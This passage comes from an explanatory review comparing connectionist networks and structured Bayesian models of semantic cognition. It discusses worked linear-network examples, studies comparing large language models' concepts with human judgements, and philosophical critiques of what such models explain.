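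They also deny that researchers can leave the mechanism until later. In one study, people learned which events predicted others. They drew the correct inferences when they had plenty of time, but when they had to respond very quickly, their learning looked more like the gradual adjustment of connection weights. The statistics were the same in both conditions, so an analysis of the ideal solution can't explain the difference. Griffiths and colleagues answer that their approach allows different mechanisms for different demands. It does, but something other than the ideal solution then has to explain which mechanism people use. Complementary learning systems are another example, because the reason for having two systems becomes clear only when one looks at what happens to overlapping patterns in a network.

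The two sides also disagree about what happens when a child who thinks dolphins are fish hears an adult say they are mammals. According to Griffiths and colleagues, a learner with an explicit hierarchy can move dolphins to another branch and change many inferences at once, while a connectionist network can't easily do this. McClelland and colleagues reply that people can memorise such a statement, but that deep changes in their concepts take years. Each side seems partly right. Using backpropagation to representation, a network can find a mammal-like pattern for an animal from the word "mammal" alone, so it can use the statement immediately. But the child already has a fish-like pattern for dolphins, and changing that permanently requires either slow training or help from a second memory system. A child could plausibly infer at once that dolphins breathe air but still think of them as fish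 for most purposes.

The 2010 articles give different accounts of the problem the learner has to solve. In the structured models, the learner tries to find the structure that best explains the data. In McClelland and colleagues' account, the learner only has to predict an object's properties in a given situation and doesn't need to decide on a structure. Kemp and Tenenbaum had suggested in *Structured models of semantic cognition* that the two approaches describe different levels, in which case a network could carry out what a structured model specifies and both could be correct. That won't resolve this disagreement, because both accounts of the problem are at Marr's computational level.

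Griffiths and colleagues defended structured statistical models partly on the grounds that they came closest to matching people in language, vision and reasoning. Large neural networks have since overtaken those models, which weakens this argument. However, engineering success is weak evidence about how people think for either kind of model.

### What a network does with rings and crossing categories

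Saxe and colleagues connected the two approaches mathematically by generating properties from graphs like Kemp and Tenenbaum's and calculating what a deep linear network would learn from them. On the three-animal tree, with presence coded as 1 and absence as −1, the correlation across many properties is 0.64 between the canary and the robin and 0.19 between the canary and the cat. Each correlation is twice the corresponding probability for the gene, minus one. A network that has learned these correlations therefore has enough information to answer questions about any pair of these animals as the tree would.

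A ring works differently from a tree. Suppose four colours lie in a circle, in the order red, yellow, green and blue, and each neighbouring pair shares one property that no other colour has. Singular value decomposition gives three modes:

| Mode | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Red against green | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |
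| Yellow against blue | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 1.41 |

The last two modes are equally strong, so the network learns them at about the same rate. If we plot one horizontally and the other vertically, red lies on the right, yellow at the top, green on the left and blue at the bottom. The hidden patterns arrange the colours in a circle. With more colours, the modes become waves around the circle, and the network learns the longest waves first.

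Networks have a clearer advantage when categories cut across one another. McClelland and colleagues point out that predatory birds, fish and mammals share some properties, while their prey share others. In a simple example with an eagle, a pigeon, a shark and a herring, the birds share three properties, the fish another three, the predators another two and the prey another two. The network learns a mode for birds against fish, with a strength of 2.45, and another for predators against prey, with a strength of 2. The eagle's pattern resembles the pigeon's on the first mode and the shark's on the second, but a single tree can place the eagle next to only one of them. A structured modeller can add a second structure for ecological roles, as Shafto and colleagues suggest, but then also needs to explain when people add a structure and how they decide which one to use.

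The network doesn't represent the ring separately from the colours. If it then had to learn the months of the year, with new input and output units, its training on colours would not bias it towards another ring. In Kemp and Tenenbaum's model, the form is a separate variable, so a learner could carry it over to a new domain. People seem to do something like this. In *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models*, participants learned abstract graphs on two successive days. Those who had seen the relevant form on the first day could infer connections they had not yet seen on the second. The deep linear network cannot make that inference, however well its hidden patterns fit the first graph.

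### Fast associations and slow structures

A hybrid theory can use both kinds of knowledge. Feeney and colleagues proposed that a slower, rule-based way of thinking supplements the associative one, based partly on three findings. People with higher IQs are more likely to prefer varied examples, as they should according to the Bayesian calculation. Children are influenced by similarity before they take account of variety. People use causal knowledge less when they have to keep something else in mind.

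The evidence from IQ is the weakest of these, because a hard question can separate high scorers from low scorers even if everyone uses the same process. The evidence from age is a problem for structured models too. The same calculation produced both the 0.82 for a similar animal and the advantage of varied examples, so it doesn't explain why children show one effect years before the other.

Memory load is more informative because experimenters can impose it. In *The Engine of Thought Is a Hybrid* (2014), Aimée Bright and Aidan Feeney asked people to judge inductive arguments either quickly or slowly. Quick judgements depended on how strongly people associated the two categories, while causal and taxonomic knowledge better predicted slow ones. In a second experiment, people preferred arguments from cause to effect over arguments from effect to cause, a difference that the food web predicts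 but overlap between patterns fails to explain. This preference disappeared under memory load.

So connectionist and structured models may each describe people well under different conditions, but this doesn't mean that the brain has two separate reasoning systems. A network with a control mechanism, like the one Hoffman and colleagues built to simulate semantic aphasia, might also rely on strong associations when that mechanism is occupied by another task. Griffiths and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people approximate Bayesian inference by considering only a few hypotheses at a time. Memory load might reduce the number of hypotheses they consider, but a modeller would still have to show why this weakens causal knowledge more than simple association.

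### Building a prior into the weights

Another kind of hybrid uses a structured model to prepare a network for learning. Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths did this for language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They defined a prior over possible languages and used it to generate many artificial ones. The network learned each language from a few examples, and they then adjusted its starting weights so that it would learn such languages better. After many rounds, the starting weights favoured the same kinds of pattern as the prior did.

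The resulting network could learn formal patterns from little data, as a Bayesian model can, and could also learn aspects of English grammar from ordinary sentences, which are too complex for most Bayesian models. This answers the complaint that networks must begin with only weak expectations. The same method could be applied to semantic memory by training a network on gene-like properties generated from trees and disease-like properties generated from food webs. The network would then start with some expectation of how each kind of property spreads, whereas the Rumelhart network starts with small random weights. But the modeller would still have chosen the prior, and a theory of how children learn would have to explain whether their prior comes from evolution or from earlier learning.

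Griffiths has also revised the case for symbols since 2010. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake, McCoy and colleagues argue that neural networks now combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. These abilities had been some of the best evidence that human thought uses symbols, so that evidence is now much weaker. They still think symbolic systems help describe the abstract problems minds have to solve. They add that networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language.

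This position concedes that networks without built-in symbols are serious candidates at Marr's algorithmic level, but keeps a role for symbols at the computational level. A tree of species and a food web would still be useful descriptions of what someone has to learn about animals, even if nothing in the brain resembles either. McClelland and colleagues' objection to the description itself still applies, because the tree leaves out something that eagles and sharks have in common.

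## Do networks trained on raw images or text acquire human-like concepts?

The Rumelhart network does not have to recognise a canary or pick out its properties, because the modellers supplied a ready-made unit for canaries and chose the properties for the network to learn. A child, by contrast, must learn that a canary in a cage and a canary in a picture book are the same kind of thing, and must pick out wings and singing from everything else there is to notice.

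The choice of properties also affects the results. In the four-item example from the linear theory, adding one property, "brightly coloured", was enough to group the salmon with the rose. Critics can therefore object that the network finds sensible categories because its modellers had already chosen properties that suited those categories.

Rogers and McClelland acknowledged this limitation. Jain, Lake and Gureckis (2020), in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, addressed it by training a network directly on the pixels of pictures of category members. They report that it reproduced "several of the predictions" of the original model, but their published account is a one-page abstract that gives no figures and doesn't list which ones.

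Training a network on pixels also addresses only half of the objection, because if modellers still choose the answers it has to learn, they still decide what counts as a property. Language models avoid this problem because they learn to predict the next word in text that people wrote for other purposes. That still leaves open whether the concepts they form resemble people's.

### Which is the odd one out?

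One way to find out is to give people and networks the same task. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a large collection of human judgements about 1,854 objects. On each trial, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. In a trial reprinted in *Centaur* (2024), the choices were a ladle, a water bottle and a pug, and the person picked the pug. The third object can affect how alike the other two seem. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

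Here is an invented example with four things, which make four possible questions:

| Three things | Person's odd one out | Network's odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| canary, robin, salmon | salmon | salmon |
| canary, robin, oak | oak | oak |
| canary, salmon, oak | oak | salmon |
| robin, salmon, oak | oak | salmon |

Each pair appears in two questions. Its similarity is the share of those questions in which the pair stayed together:

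| Pair | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| canary and robin | 1 | 1 |
| canary and salmon | 0.5 | 0 |
| robin and salmon | 0.5 | 0 |
| canary and oak | 0 | 0.5 |
| robin and oak | 0 | 0.5 |
| salmon and oak | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.4. The person's column seems to reflect what kind of thing each item is, while the network's seems to reflect where the item is found. Laakso and Cottrell compared networks with one another in much the same way.

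Some networks can't answer questions, so researchers infer their choices from their activations. For an image-trained network, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) took three pictures at a time, multiplied the activations for each pair unit by unit, and added up the results. The pair with the highest total counted as the most similar, which left the third picture as the odd one out.

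Researchers can also ask people to rate how similar two things are, or collect lists of features and measure how much they overlap. People disagree whatever the method, so no model can predict every answer. The best possible score, called the noise ceiling, is about 67% for the odd-one-out judgements, where guessing gives 33%.

### One set of concepts or several?

If people have a stable set of concepts, different methods should reveal the same similarities among them. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, including Timothy Rogers, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians.

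The researchers used feature lists from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and two sets of judgements from Americans. Some Americans chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and others rated all 435 pairs of words on a seven-point scale. The researchers turned each of the three datasets into a three-dimensional map, then measured how much of the variation in distances on one map was explained by the distances on another. The figure was 96% for the features and the choices, 84% for the features and the ratings, and 72% for the choices and the ratings.

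They then gave the same tasks to GPT-3, an early large language model. The table shows how well each of its maps accounted for the human ones.

| GPT-3's map | People's features | People's choices | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its own features and choices. Suresh and colleagues conclude that such models may lack the common core that the hub provides in their theory of the brain. A transformer computes its pattern for a word partly from the surrounding words, so changing the task could change the concept.

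This conclusion depends heavily on the ratings. GPT-3's features and choices agreed at 72%, the same as the lowest figure for people, so the model may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The maps are also a fairly easy test of agreement, because any map that puts the tools at one end and the reptiles at the other will get much of the variation right.

The feature task shows that the form of a question can greatly affect the results. GPT-3's lists linked concepts with features in 786 cases. When the researchers asked it about every possible combination, such as whether an alligator has wheels, it answered yes for 7,845 of 17,400. The full set of answers matched people's concepts better than the lists did, so the features a model lists are a poor guide to what it has learned.

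### Sixty-six dimensions

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, repeated the odd-one-out experiment with networks on a much larger scale. They gave two models 4.7 million of the questions that people had answered. GPT-3.5 received a name and definition for each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures.

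They then looked for a small number of dimensions that could explain the choices. Their method gives each object a weight of zero or more on every dimension and adjusts the weights until the objects that stay together in those choices have similar weights. They kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match an earlier analysis of people.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted from the dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
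| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

The first row measures how well the dimensions predict each system's own choices, so it shows only that the models' answers were orderly. The last row is better evidence that the models resemble people, because people and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology, though nobody had told the models to use them.

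Only people had dimensions for red, white and black, or for tubular things. The models had some narrower dimensions, such as those for frozen treats and livestock. The models also used fewer dimensions for each object. Explaining nearly all of the predictable choices took 3 to 8 dimensions per object for GPT-3.5, compared with 7 to 13 for people.

A lack of sight may not explain the missing colours. GPT-3.5 could hardly have used colour in this test, because a definition of a mug doesn't mention that the mug in the photograph is red. Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black. Du and colleagues suggest that prompts could direct a model to such attributes. If so, part of the difference lies in what a model treats as relevant to the question.

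Du and colleagues also examined SimCLR, a network that learns from unlabelled pictures without any text, and found almost no dimensions that concerned meaning. Rogers and McClelland's theory would predict this, because nothing in a network's training teaches it to group a hammer with a saw if it only ever compares pictures.

These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of current ones. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal patterns of LLaMA3-70B, a larger text model, to predict people's choices, and the accuracy of the predictions remained below the noise ceiling. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) proposes using dimensions derived from behaviour to bring models that accept images closer to people on the same task.

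### Knowing a flower without smelling one

People have concepts of much more than the objects in photographs. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words, including abstract ones such as "justice". Seven scales covered general properties such as size, emotional value and how easy the thing is to imagine. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part.

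The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. They counted a model as matching people on a scale if they found no evidence that it agreed with individuals less than those individuals agreed with one another. The models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. GPT-4 made all six sensory and motor matches.

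GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. To test whether the images helped, Xu and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings on each scale followed their ratings for vision. The closeness of this match accounted for 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and the researchers say they couldn't isolate the effect of the images. GPT-4's taste ratings matched an individual person's almost exactly as well as another person's did, while GPT-3.5's fell far short. Pictures contain no tastes, and people's taste ratings are practically unrelated to their vision ratings, so more or better text may have contributed to this improvement.

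Xu and colleagues also cite studies in which people born with limited vision represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. These studies show that language can replace a good deal of direct experience, although the participants had other senses, which a text-only model lacks.

The hub-and-spoke theory explains both findings reasonably well. A text-trained network resembles a hub with a single spoke, for language. It can learn what people's descriptions reveal, including that flowers smell nice. It will do worse on things people seldom describe, such as how much they use their legs or torso when dealing with something. Even a perfect rating would show only that a model has learned how people experience flowers, which a person could learn from a book.

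### Robins, penguins and compression

According to the linear theory, a network that learns a category should also learn how typical each item is of it. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this in more than 40 language models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s.

The researchers first sorted the models' patterns for the items into clusters and compared the clusters with people's categories. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, which has 340 million adjustable numbers, scored 0.60 and did as well as models a hundred times its size. The much older word2vec also came close to the large models.

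To test typicality, researchers measured how close a model's pattern for a word such as "robin" was to its pattern for "bird", then compared these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. So the models seemed to distinguish birds from other things, but captured little of which birds people consider typical.

The measure may be partly at fault. It treats the closeness of two words as a judgement of typicality, but a model might answer quite differently if asked how typical robins and penguins are as birds. Du and colleagues found such a difference for similarity in Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both pictures and text. Its internal distances correlated with people's judgements at 0.42, while its odd-one-out choices correlated at 0.70. For Llama 3.1 the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.51. Shani and colleagues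 needed access to the models' internal patterns, so they couldn't test the leading commercial models.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more than people do. Their score adds two quantities, and lower is better. The first is how many bits of information a category gives about which item it is. With eight items, two categories of four give one bit, and four categories of two give two bits. The second is how widely the items in a category spread around their average. The models' clusters always scored better than people's categories, which they take to mean that people sacrifice efficiency for richer and more flexible concepts.

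This comparison is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. The clustering method minimizes the spread around each average, and a smaller spread gives a better score. Categories that people drew up for other purposes would probably score worse even if the model's concepts were otherwise identical to theirs.

### The shape of a hierarchy

A language model could represent a hierarchy in the directions of its patterns, without nodes and links like Quillian's. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the model represents a narrower concept as the broader one plus a step at right angles to it.

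For example, let "animal" be (1, 0), "bird" (1, 0.5) and "fish" (1, −0.5). The step from animal to bird is (0, 0.5), which is at right angles to (1, 0). Changing bird to fish therefore leaves the animal component unchanged. Park and colleagues also proposed that a set of alternatives forms the corners of a simple shape, such as a triangle when there are three. They found these arrangements in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3 for over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that links words by "is a" relations.

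A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, replies that the same right angles and shapes turn up practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Some of this is elementary geometry, since any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle. And in a space of 2,048 dimensions, as in the smaller version of Gemma, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle.

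Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a better reason to think that the hierarchy is real, along with a simpler explanation of it. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's tree tend to occur near each other in text. Suppose that a measure of this, corrected for how common each word is, has these values:

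| | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tree | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bird | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fish | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

As with shared properties in the linear theory, we find the strength of a distinction by adding the values on one side and subtracting those on the other. For plants against animals, the row for "bird" gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. For birds against fish, it gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The broader distinction is stronger, and Nava and Wyart proved that this holds for any tree that keeps splitting in two, as long as words further apart in the tree occur together less often.

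The patterns in word2vec and Gemma 2B followed this order across many parts of WordNet, and much more closely than when the researchers shuffled the words. A model built only from these statistics also approximately reproduced Park and colleagues' right angles. No part of the network has to be specialised for hierarchies. This supports McClelland and colleagues' suggestion that a tree can describe what someone knows without playing any part in how they think. Some domains produce shapes other than trees. Related work predicts a circle for the months of the year, much like the ring of colours in the linear theory.

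### Do language models learn broad distinctions first?

A distinction can be strong in a finished network even if the network didn't learn it first. In the linear theory, networks learn stronger distinctions earlier, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that a small transformer learned broad distinctions first. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports the same order in another small transformer, which learned an artificial grammar with categories at several levels. It had separated the broadest categories by training step 24,000 of 150,000 and learned the narrower ones gradually afterward.

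The evidence from full-sized models is less direct. Shani and colleagues examined OLMo-7B at 57 points in its training. Its agreement with people's categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then rose slowly. But they compared the model with only one set of categories, so the result doesn't show whether it distinguished animals from plants before it distinguished birds from fish.

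*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that early in training, word frequency dominates a model's predictions and the influence of similarity in meaning rises. This fits the earlier point that frequency can lead a model to learn some distinctions sooner.

Large models may not differentiate their concepts steadily. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared versions of a 16-layer model from the Allen Institute for AI saved during training. The similarities between concepts kept changing while the learning rate was high, and settled only as the rate fell towards zero. The linear theory assumes a small learning rate, so its smooth curves may describe the end of such training better than the beginning.

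### Is the learner too unlike a child?

Language models support Rogers and McClelland's claim that a general learner can acquire conceptual structure by correcting its predictions. Nobody gave them a list of properties or a neatly grouped training set, yet they learned to distinguish much the same kinds of things as people do. This challenges the view that such distinctions can't be learned from experience without prior concepts.

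But the objection about ready-made features also applies to text, in a different form. People have already divided the world into canaries, robins and oaks, and have written down which of them are birds. The word "canary" looks the same in every sentence, so the model, like the Rumelhart network, doesn't have to recognise canaries. Its success shows that prediction can extract a great deal of conceptual structure from language, but not that prediction could have found that structure in sights and sounds, as a baby would have to.

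Language models also learn from far more text than any child encounters. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, which is 2,000 times as long as a ten-year-old has lived.

After its first 1,000 training steps, OLMo had processed about 4 billion words and parts of words, but its categories still had almost nothing in common with people's. Reading that much text would take a person roughly 70 to 90 years at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. Infants, by contrast, distinguish toy animals from toy furniture before they are one. The comparison is a little unfair because the network had adjusted its weights only 1,000 times, each time on the basis of about 4 million words. With smaller and more frequent adjustments, it might have learned more from the same text.

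The amount of data a network needs is irrelevant to whether learning by prediction can produce human-like categories at all, but it is crucial to whether children learn this way, because a nativist can argue that innate knowledge is what lets a child manage with so little. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that a learner needs less language when experience of the real world is richer and connects more kinds of information. A child who chases a pigeon sees it, hears it and finds out what it does when someone runs at it, all within a few seconds.

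Training networks on a realistic amount of recordings of what children see and hear would be a fairer test than training them on more text. If such a network separated animals from furniture before it had learned any names, the objection that networks need far more data than children would be much weaker. If it still needed a hundred times a child's experience, the case for something innate would be stronger, though the difference might instead come from the child's ability to act on things and see what happens.

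## Does a network that reproduces the data explain the mind?

Suppose a network trained on recordings of what a baby sees and hears begins to separate animals from furniture at the same age as the baby. We might still not know why either of them does so. Michael McCloskey, who with Neal Cohen had discovered catastrophic interference, raised this worry in *Networks and Theories* (1991). He argued that a connectionist network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, although it may help researchers develop theories.

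### A network that nobody understands

McCloskey's main example was a 1989 model of reading by Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland, a network trained to turn the spellings of 2,897 one-syllable words into codes for their sounds. It made its largest errors on the words that people take longest to read aloud. Both the network and people had trouble with unusual pronunciations in rare words, such as "pint", but not in common ones, such as "have".

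Seidenberg and McClelland explained this in general terms. Similar words share weights, and training on a common word changes those weights more often. McCloskey thought this was too vague to account for the detailed results. The network is fully specified, but its designers did not mean every detail, such as its 200 hidden units, as a claim about readers. Someone therefore has to say which features matter, which is hard without knowing how the trained network works. A conventional programmer writes each step and can usually say what it is for, whereas a connectionist designs a network that learns, trains it, and then has to find out what it learned.

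When Farah and McClelland damaged the visual units in their network, it lost knowledge of living things, which they attributed to the proportions of visual and functional features. But they had also chosen a learning rule, a number of units and an activation function. If one of those choices produced the result, the simulation doesn't support their hypothesis.

McCloskey suggested treating networks as biologists treat laboratory animals. Experimenters can do things to rats that they can't do to people, and the results may suggest a theory of human memory, though the rat itself isn't one. Rogers and McClelland did this kind of work when they measured the error signals inside the Rumelhart network.

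The reading model shows why such work matters. In 1990 Derek Besner and colleagues found that it pronounced only about 60% of invented words such as "nust" acceptably, while people manage over 90%. In 1996 David Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Karalyn Patterson traced the problem to how the first model coded spelling and sound. The same letter activated different units in different contexts, so much of what the network learned about it in one word did not carry over to others. A network with a better code read invented words about as well as people do. The researchers also derived an equation for how a word's frequency and its resemblance to other words combine to affect the output of a simpler network. They came to understand the model, but the general principles alone had not been enough to determine which code to use.

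### Describing and explaining

According to Goldsmith (1998), Seidenberg replied to McCloskey in 1993 using Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory gives an orderly account of some experimental results, while an explanatory theory derives them from principles that also apply elsewhere. For example, "children distinguish animals from plants before birds from fish" is a description. We explain the pattern if we can derive it from how a gradual, error-correcting learner works, and if the same principles help explain how people learn to read.

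On this view, simulations are useful because people can't easily work out what such principles imply. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, had already argued that modelling reveals the empirical implications of general principles. For example, few readers who knew only that a network learns gradually from its errors would guess that its answer to "can salmon fly?" gets worse before it gets better.

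Goldsmith was responding to the psychologist Christopher Green, who asked in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* what connectionist models are if they aren't theories, and why anyone should pay attention to them. Green worried that the terms of a scientific theory normally stand for something, as "gene" does, while a network contains hundreds of units and connections that a modeller could often rearrange without losing the fit to the data. Goldsmith thought Green was looking for a descriptive theory in Seidenberg's sense. His reply is reasonable only if the principles are definite enough to serve as the explanation.

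Connectionists also disagree with their rivals about what such principles should describe. *Commentary on Anderson and Lebiere*, a connectionist response to two modellers who favour symbols, treats people's symbolic thought as something that emerges from lower-level processes. It denies only that the principles of processing and learning belong at the symbolic level.

### Seven principles

Rogers and McClelland make their claim on behalf of a set of principles rather than a particular network. In plain words, the theory depends on these seven:

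1. People learn by predicting what they will encounter and correcting their errors.
2. Each experience changes the connection weights only slightly.
3. The weights start out small and random, so the learner at first treats everything alike.
4. A concept is a pattern over many units, which other concepts also use.
5. Errors about every kind of property adjust some of the same weights.
6. Properties that vary together as a set have the most influence on what the learner treats as similar.
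7. A new object can get a suitable pattern of activation before any weights change.

None of these mentions plants, animals or the number of units in a layer, so the claim goes beyond the simulation. Most of them also rule something out. For example, the fifth rules out a network with a separate pool of hidden units for each relation, which can't learn that wings go with flying. The sixth is more a consequence of the others than a separate assumption, which counts in the theory's favour because a consequence can be tested.

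The first claim, that people learn concepts by error correction, is harder to test with evidence from patients. Shtyrov and colleagues' network learned without backpropagation, yet damaging it caused some of the same impairments seen in patients. So some of the data that fit Rogers and McClelland's theory would also fit a theory without error correction.

### What the modellers could have done differently

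Gary Marcus and Frank Keil were harsher in their 2008 commentary, *Concepts, Correlations, and Some Challenges for Connectionist Cognition*. They called the models underconstrained, incomplete and psychologically implausible, and complained that Rogers and McClelland dwelt on successes and paid too little attention to known limitations. The models are incomplete, since the Rumelhart network can't represent who ate whom. It is also implausible that children learn by going through the same 32 examples hundreds of times, though Rogers and McClelland never claimed that they literally do.

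A model is underconstrained if its designer has so many free choices that the model could have fitted other results just as well. We can check how much some of these choices matter in the four-item network from the linear theory. The table shows how various changes to the network or its training set affect the time, in units of τ, that each distinction takes to come within 0.01 of its full strength.

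| Version | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with each mode starting at 0.01 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Each mode starts at 0.0001 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Each mode starts at 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Each item gains seven properties that no other item has | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Only two hidden units | 3.0 | never |

The broad distinction comes first in every row, but its lead varies a great deal and almost disappears when each item has seven extra properties. Once there are enough hidden units, adding more would make no difference, provided the modes start at the same strengths. Doubling the learning rate would halve the number of epochs.

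The model therefore predicts the order for data like these, since a modeller could reverse it only by changing what the items have in common or how often some of them appear. It barely predicts the timing, because a modeller could lengthen or shorten the gap by changing details that nobody has measured in children.

When to stop training is another free choice. Nothing links epochs to months of age, so Rogers and McClelland could choose epochs that gave a suitable contrast when they compared the network at 500 and 2,500 epochs with younger and older children. A stricter test would use one task to find the epoch at which the network matches four-year-olds, then use the network at that epoch to predict the same children's answers on a different task. This would require one network for both tasks, but Rogers and McClelland used several training sets for different findings. Marcus and Keil seem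 to be right on this point.

### Does the mathematics answer McCloskey?

McCloskey wanted someone to identify the features of a network that are responsible for its behaviour. The linear theory does this for progressive differentiation. It shows that the order of differentiation depends on the structure of the data, a hidden layer and small starting weights, while the learning rate affects only the speed. We can now derive what that network will do before running it, so we no longer have to study it by experiment, as we would a laboratory animal.

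This explains why the network behaves as it does, but it doesn't show that children behave the same way for the same reason. The equations would apply to any learner in which a distinction grows in proportion to both its present strength and the remaining error. The brain might satisfy them without using backpropagation, or it might learn distinctions in the same order for a different reason, such as immature eyesight that blurs fine details.

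The theory also covers only some of the simulations. It doesn't explain how the Rumelhart network combines an item with a relation, or how damage affects an attractor network. When Guest and Cooper tried to rebuild the simulation of semantic dementia, their network failed to match the patients. Without a mathematical analysis, they could only suggest possible reasons for the failure, which is the situation McCloskey described.

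### What would have counted against the theory?

Several findings could have counted strongly against the theory. Patients in the early stages of semantic dementia could have usually mistaken canaries for plants but still told them from robins. Billman and Knutson's participants could have learned an isolated correlation just as well as one that belonged to a larger set. Months of play with objects grouped by shape could have made no difference to how toddlers extended names.

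The model correctly predicted that patients would have trouble classifying fruit as living things, which is the best answer to the charge that such models are underconstrained. Rogers and colleagues had based their artificial objects on people's lists and drawings, so they were not free to make fruit more similar to animals.

Patients who lose knowledge of only one category have provided a less severe test of the theory. Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers could accommodate even a case like that of Adam, the boy who had meningitis as a newborn, by giving their network more realistic connections. This was sensible because they based the connections on studies of the brain. But if modellers could add any pathway they needed to fit a new patient, such cases could never count against the theory.

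In *Time for a re-think* (2008), the psychologist Philip Quinlan praised Rogers and McClelland's outline of what such networks can do, but thought the problems called for rational models, which start from what a good solution to the learner's problem would be. These models state their assumptions more openly, but the modeller still has at least as many choices to make. In the example of the canary's gene, the answers depended on what the modeller assumed about how a teacher had picked the canary. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis accused Bayesian modellers of telling "just-so stories", because they could adjust the prior, the likelihood or the definition of the problem after seeing the data. Both networks and rational models need independent measurements of what the learner has experienced.

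### Semantic cognition or statistics?

In *Semantic cognition or data mining?* (2008), the psychologists Denny Borsboom and Ingmar Visser object to the theory on different grounds, arguing that Rogers and McClelland's networks never acquire semantics. A network receives only rows of zeros and ones, and it sorts them by a statistical procedure that would work just as well if the numbers meant nothing.

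Suppose we relabel the canary and the salmon in the four-item network as two savings accounts, the oak and the rose as two mortgages, and "moves" as "pays interest". The numbers in the training set stay the same, so the network learns the same weights. Only the modeller's labels connect it to living things or banking.

Borsboom and Visser's objection leaves Rogers and McClelland with a dilemma, because a standard statistics package can find the same groups in the same table as the network does. If the network has learned what canaries are, then apparently the package has too, which seems absurd. If neither has, then on Borsboom and Visser's view the network can't be the basis for a theory of semantic cognition.

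The first option is less absurd than it looks, because a neuron in the visual system has no direct contact with dogs either. It receives electrical and chemical signals from other cells, and if that ruled out meaning, brains would have no semantics. But a person's neurons are connected to dogs through eyes, ears and hands, while the package has only a table that someone typed in. So one could say that statistical learning is part of what gives people concepts, but that it must work on signals with the right connections to the world. A package linked to a camera and a robot arm might then have a better claim to concepts than one that analyses a spreadsheet.

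Accepting the second option weakens the theory less than Borsboom and Visser suppose. A computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything, but it can still explain how the stomach works. Similarly, a network that doesn't know what a canary is might explain why people learn about canaries in a certain order. The objection is correct that the theory doesn't explain how a pattern of activation comes to be about canaries. But Kemp and Tenenbaum's model also starts from a table of objects and features, so the objection doesn't favour structured models.

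In *A Simple Model from a Powerful Framework that Spans Levels of Analysis*, Rogers and McClelland answer the commentaries and argue that connectionist models have important uses besides fitting data and making predictions. They treat the labelled units as stand-ins for what a child perceives, so the simulation begins after perception. This is a legitimate simplification if the question is how knowledge becomes organised, but answering Borsboom and Visser's question would require a theory of perception.

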